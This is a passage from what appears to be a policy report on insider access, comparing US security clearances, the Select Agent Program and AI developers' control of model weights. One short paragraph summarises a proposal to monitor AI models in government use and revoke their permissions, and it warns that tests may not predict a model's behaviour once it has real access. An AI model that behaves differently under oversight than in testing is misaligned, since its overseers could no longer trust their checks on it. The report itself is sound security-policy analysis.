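| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 70% |

Contractors made up 24 per cent of eligible people but 32 per cent of those in access. One reason is that the government clears many people who support the military in case they need access later. Someone who used the eligibility figures to decide how much attention to give contractors would give them too little. The "other" row may include more contractors, because one of the three databases doesn't record whether a person is a contractor. If everyone in that row were a contractor, contractors would make up about 43 per cent of people in access.

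Newer figures cover only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. ClearanceJobs reports about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, and 2.2 to 2.4 million in access in recent years. The department's eligible count seems to exceed the 2019 count for the whole government, which suggests that the two counts use different rules. The newer count includes people who have left but remain eligible, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. It excludes four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA).

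The government's other clearance statistics are often unreliable too. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from seven agencies and found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete. Many of these statistics concerned processing times, so the result doesn't show how inaccurate the headcounts were. GAO's auditors could compare an agency's totals only with its own case records, so they would have missed any errors or omissions in those records.

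Officials have also disagreed with outsiders about how much to publish. ODNI left the split between staff and contractors out of its 2016 report because that information "might be of value to our adversaries", according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*. A total in the millions would give a spy little help in choosing whom to approach. The 2019 report includes the split again.

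### The 2014 review of intelligence contractors

Clearance records don't show how much contract labour an agency uses. To track this, US intelligence agencies compile a yearly inventory of "core" contractors, who work beside government staff and do similar jobs. The inventory leaves out widely available services such as building security.

GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) examined the inventories of eight civilian organisations, including the CIA and FBI. It compared 287 records from fiscal years 2010 and 2011 with the contracts behind them. GAO had planned to go back to 2007, but some officials couldn't find the earlier records or said that retrieving them would take too long.

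The agencies lacked documents to support the number of contractors they had reported in 37 per cent of the records. The reported spending was wrong by more than 10 per cent in about a fifth of the records. Agencies calculated staffing in full-time equivalents, which measure the amount of work rather than the number of people. Some used the hours a contractor had billed, while others used the hours they had expected when they signed the contract. For one contract, the first method gave 16 full-time equivalents and the second gave 27.

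Officials told Congress that the number of core contractors had fallen by about 30 per cent between 2009 and 2011. Some of that fall came from changes in the definition. One agency had stopped reporting its IT help-desk contractors, although its use of contractors had not changed. Help-desk staff can often reset passwords, so a security team would want to include them, even if leaving them out may have made sense for a study of labour costs.

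The auditors' sample was not representative and left out some sensitive contracts, so these percentages don't apply to the whole inventory. The review is still good evidence that agencies with strict security can have poor records of their contract labour.

In August 2015 the office that compiles the inventory revised its rules, which now required it to issue guidance on who counts as a core contractor, review each agency's method and check at least two agencies' figures for accuracy every year. The inventory also began to record up to three functions for each contract, and whether any of them was critical. But GAO closed five of its ten recommendations as not implemented. One of the five would have required agencies to decide how much of each function contractors should perform. Instead of adding this requirement, the office removed its existing rules on workforce planning from the directive.

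### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company. He had a Top Secret clearance and, as Pistillo and colleagues note, his job gave him access to classified information. He copied a large number of secret documents and gave some to journalists. He had already held a clearance in an earlier contracting job, so the official count of 4.9 million people for October 2012 presumably included him, as a perfect count would have.

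The quality of the vetting is a separate problem. The government later accused USIS, which had carried out Snowden's most recent background check, of submitting hundreds of thousands of unfinished investigations. A better check might have raised questions about him, but there is no proof that it would have stopped him. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, and vetting can't reliably predict who will come to believe their employer is acting wrongly.

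The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, who could move files that most staff could not. After the leak, the agency's director announced two-person authorisation for some of their work and a plan to cut their number by about 90 per cent. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, cutting 1,000 administrators to 100 would lower the yearly chance of at least one bad actor from 63 to 9.5 per cent, even if the remaining administrators were no more trustworthy than before.

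### Approving people to handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates dozens of viruses, bacteria and toxins that could seriously harm people, animals or crops, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. Congress created the present system in 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists.

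To hold any of these agents, an organisation must first register, naming the agents, the rooms, a responsible official and every person who needs access. Each person sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI, which looks for legal grounds to exclude them, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture then decides whether to approve them. For the most dangerous agents, the organisation must also assess each person's suitability and keep assessing it. Inspectors visit before registration and can return without warning.

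Under the regulations, people have access to an agent if they possess it or could gain possession of it, even if they never touch it. A cleaner who can enter the room alone and open an unlocked freezer therefore needs approval, but a properly escorted visitor may not need it. AI developers could apply the same test to model weights.

A person's approval and the organisation's registration both expire after at most three years. The government can withdraw a person's approval earlier, and the organisation can end their access at any time. If it does, its responsible official must immediately notify the government and give the reason. By contrast, the Department of War's clearance total can include someone who left months ago.

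In the early 2020s the programme had roughly 230 registered organisations and about 8,000 approved people, few enough for officials to decide on each person individually.

Even this system can miss whole groups of people, because it depends on laboratories knowing what they have. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The vials were unregistered, so nobody had approved the people who could enter the room. In 2015, the Defense Department disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had sent out live anthrax for years, believing it was dead. Many of the recipients unknowingly had access to a dangerous agent. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it failed to notice that roughly 50,000 vendor workers were using its models without bioweapon classifiers.

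### Comparing both systems with AI developers

| | US security clearances | Select agents | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of access | Eligibility, admission and a need to know | Having an agent, or being able to get it | No general one; the EU code covers people who might reasonably obtain unreleased weights |
| Individual vetting | The government investigates and decides | The FBI checks, and a regulator decides | The company decides |
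| Central register | Several databases, which officials combine | One national programme | No public sign of one |
| Outside inspection | ODNI teams, inspectors general and GAO | Regulators, sometimes without warning | Mostly by invitation |

The legal definition of access to select agents would be the easiest part for AI regulators to adopt, because a developer can apply it to its own records without waiting for a new agency. It would also settle whether the proposed access reports should count someone who could request access, because it would cover anyone able to get the weights.

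If one developer dismissed a contractor for stealing files, another could learn this from a central register, but not from its own list, before giving the same person access. A single approval would also avoid repeated checks on vendors' staff who work for several developers. However, a register could lead developers to wrongly exclude someone because of an unproven accusation, so people would need a way to see and challenge their records.

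Outside inspection is useful only if inspectors can examine the underlying records. GAO describes ODNI teams that read case files and interview staff at about 30 agencies or parts of agencies each year. It is harder to ensure that inspectors are independent. In 2017 GAO criticised the Select Agent Program because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture ran some of the laboratories it regulated. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own inspector creates a similar conflict of interest.

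### Where the comparison breaks down

People must usually enter a room to take a pathogen, so a laboratory can record nearly every occasion when someone could have taken one. But staff can reach an unreleased AI model from home, through a vendor's platform or by asking an AI agent to use it, so a developer has to record connections as well as entrances. Even with those records, it may not know who is using an account.

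A thief can grow more of a bacterium from a tiny sample, just as someone with one copy of a model's weights can make more. But keeping a pathogen alive takes equipment and skill, whereas a computer can easily make an exact copy of a file. Classified documents are a closer match for weights and algorithmic insights, since people can copy them or remember their contents. Intelligence agencies' experience is therefore more relevant to theft from developers, even though the Select Agent Program has a tidier count of people with access.

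Data workers would also be hard for either system to cover, because there are so many of them and they live in many countries. Anthropic had 50,000 vendor workers, about six times the number of people approved to handle select agents in the United States. The FBI can check American criminal records, but it may have no useful information about a worker in Nairobi or Manila.

Rapid hiring would also leave many new employees waiting for clearance. Government investigations for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret clearances, took an average of 82 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Anthropic added at least 4,360 employees in 21 months, or about 208 a month. If each had waited 82 days, about 560 would have been waiting at any one time. The government shortens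 the wait by letting most people start after a preliminary check, which took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions. A 24-day wait would reduce the number waiting to about 160.

### Proposals for clearance-like vetting

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for intense vetting and security clearances at leading AI companies. Gekker and colleagues also propose vetting, adapted to sensitive AI systems, and want the government to share classified threat intelligence with developers. Some employees would need clearances to receive it, but not everyone who works with a model would.

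The best argument for government involvement is that a private company can't check whether an applicant appears in classified intelligence files, and a criminal-record search would probably reveal nothing about a capable foreign agent. The government has also replaced most periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks to look for new problems such as an arrest. A developer that checks people only at hiring would miss these problems.

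Pistillo and colleagues propose something similar for AI models that the government uses. Officials would define the behaviour that disqualifies a model from access, monitor the model throughout its use, and revoke its permissions if it behaved that way. This avoids many of the objections to vetting people, since a model has no private finances or family abroad. But investigators judge people partly on their past conduct, and a new model has hardly any. Officials would have to rely largely on tests to approve it, and those may not predict how it behaves with real access.

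The cost of vetting depends heavily on how many people are checked. If a thorough investigation cost $6,000, a figure assumed for illustration, the invented company would pay $210,000 to check the 35 people who can read its weights. Checking all 3,165 current insiders, most of whom can't read the weights, would cost about $19 million, or 90 times as much. Delay may be a bigger problem than the expense. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process, and AI researchers have plenty of other employers to choose from.

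A standard clearance would be especially disruptive because it normally requires US citizenship. MacroPolo, a research group, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, but a citizens-only rule would clearly exclude many of the people who build these models. A company that adopted such a rule on its own could also be breaking the law, since US employers generally may not discriminate by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

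The Select Agent Program has a narrower rule that excludes people from countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, unless they are permanent US residents. Most foreign-born researchers could still qualify. The rule would do little to ease concerns about Chinese espionage, because China isn't on the list. But excluding every Chinese citizen would penalise thousands of honest people and might push some of them to work for rivals abroad.

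Vetting also collects information that people have good reason to keep private. The US clearance form asks about debts, drug use, foreign contacts and some kinds of mental health treatment. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A register of everyone with access to frontier models would also attract foreign intelligence services, because it would identify people worth recruiting and might reveal how to pressure them. A safer design would give the developer only the vetting decision and its expiry date, and keep the investigation file elsewhere.
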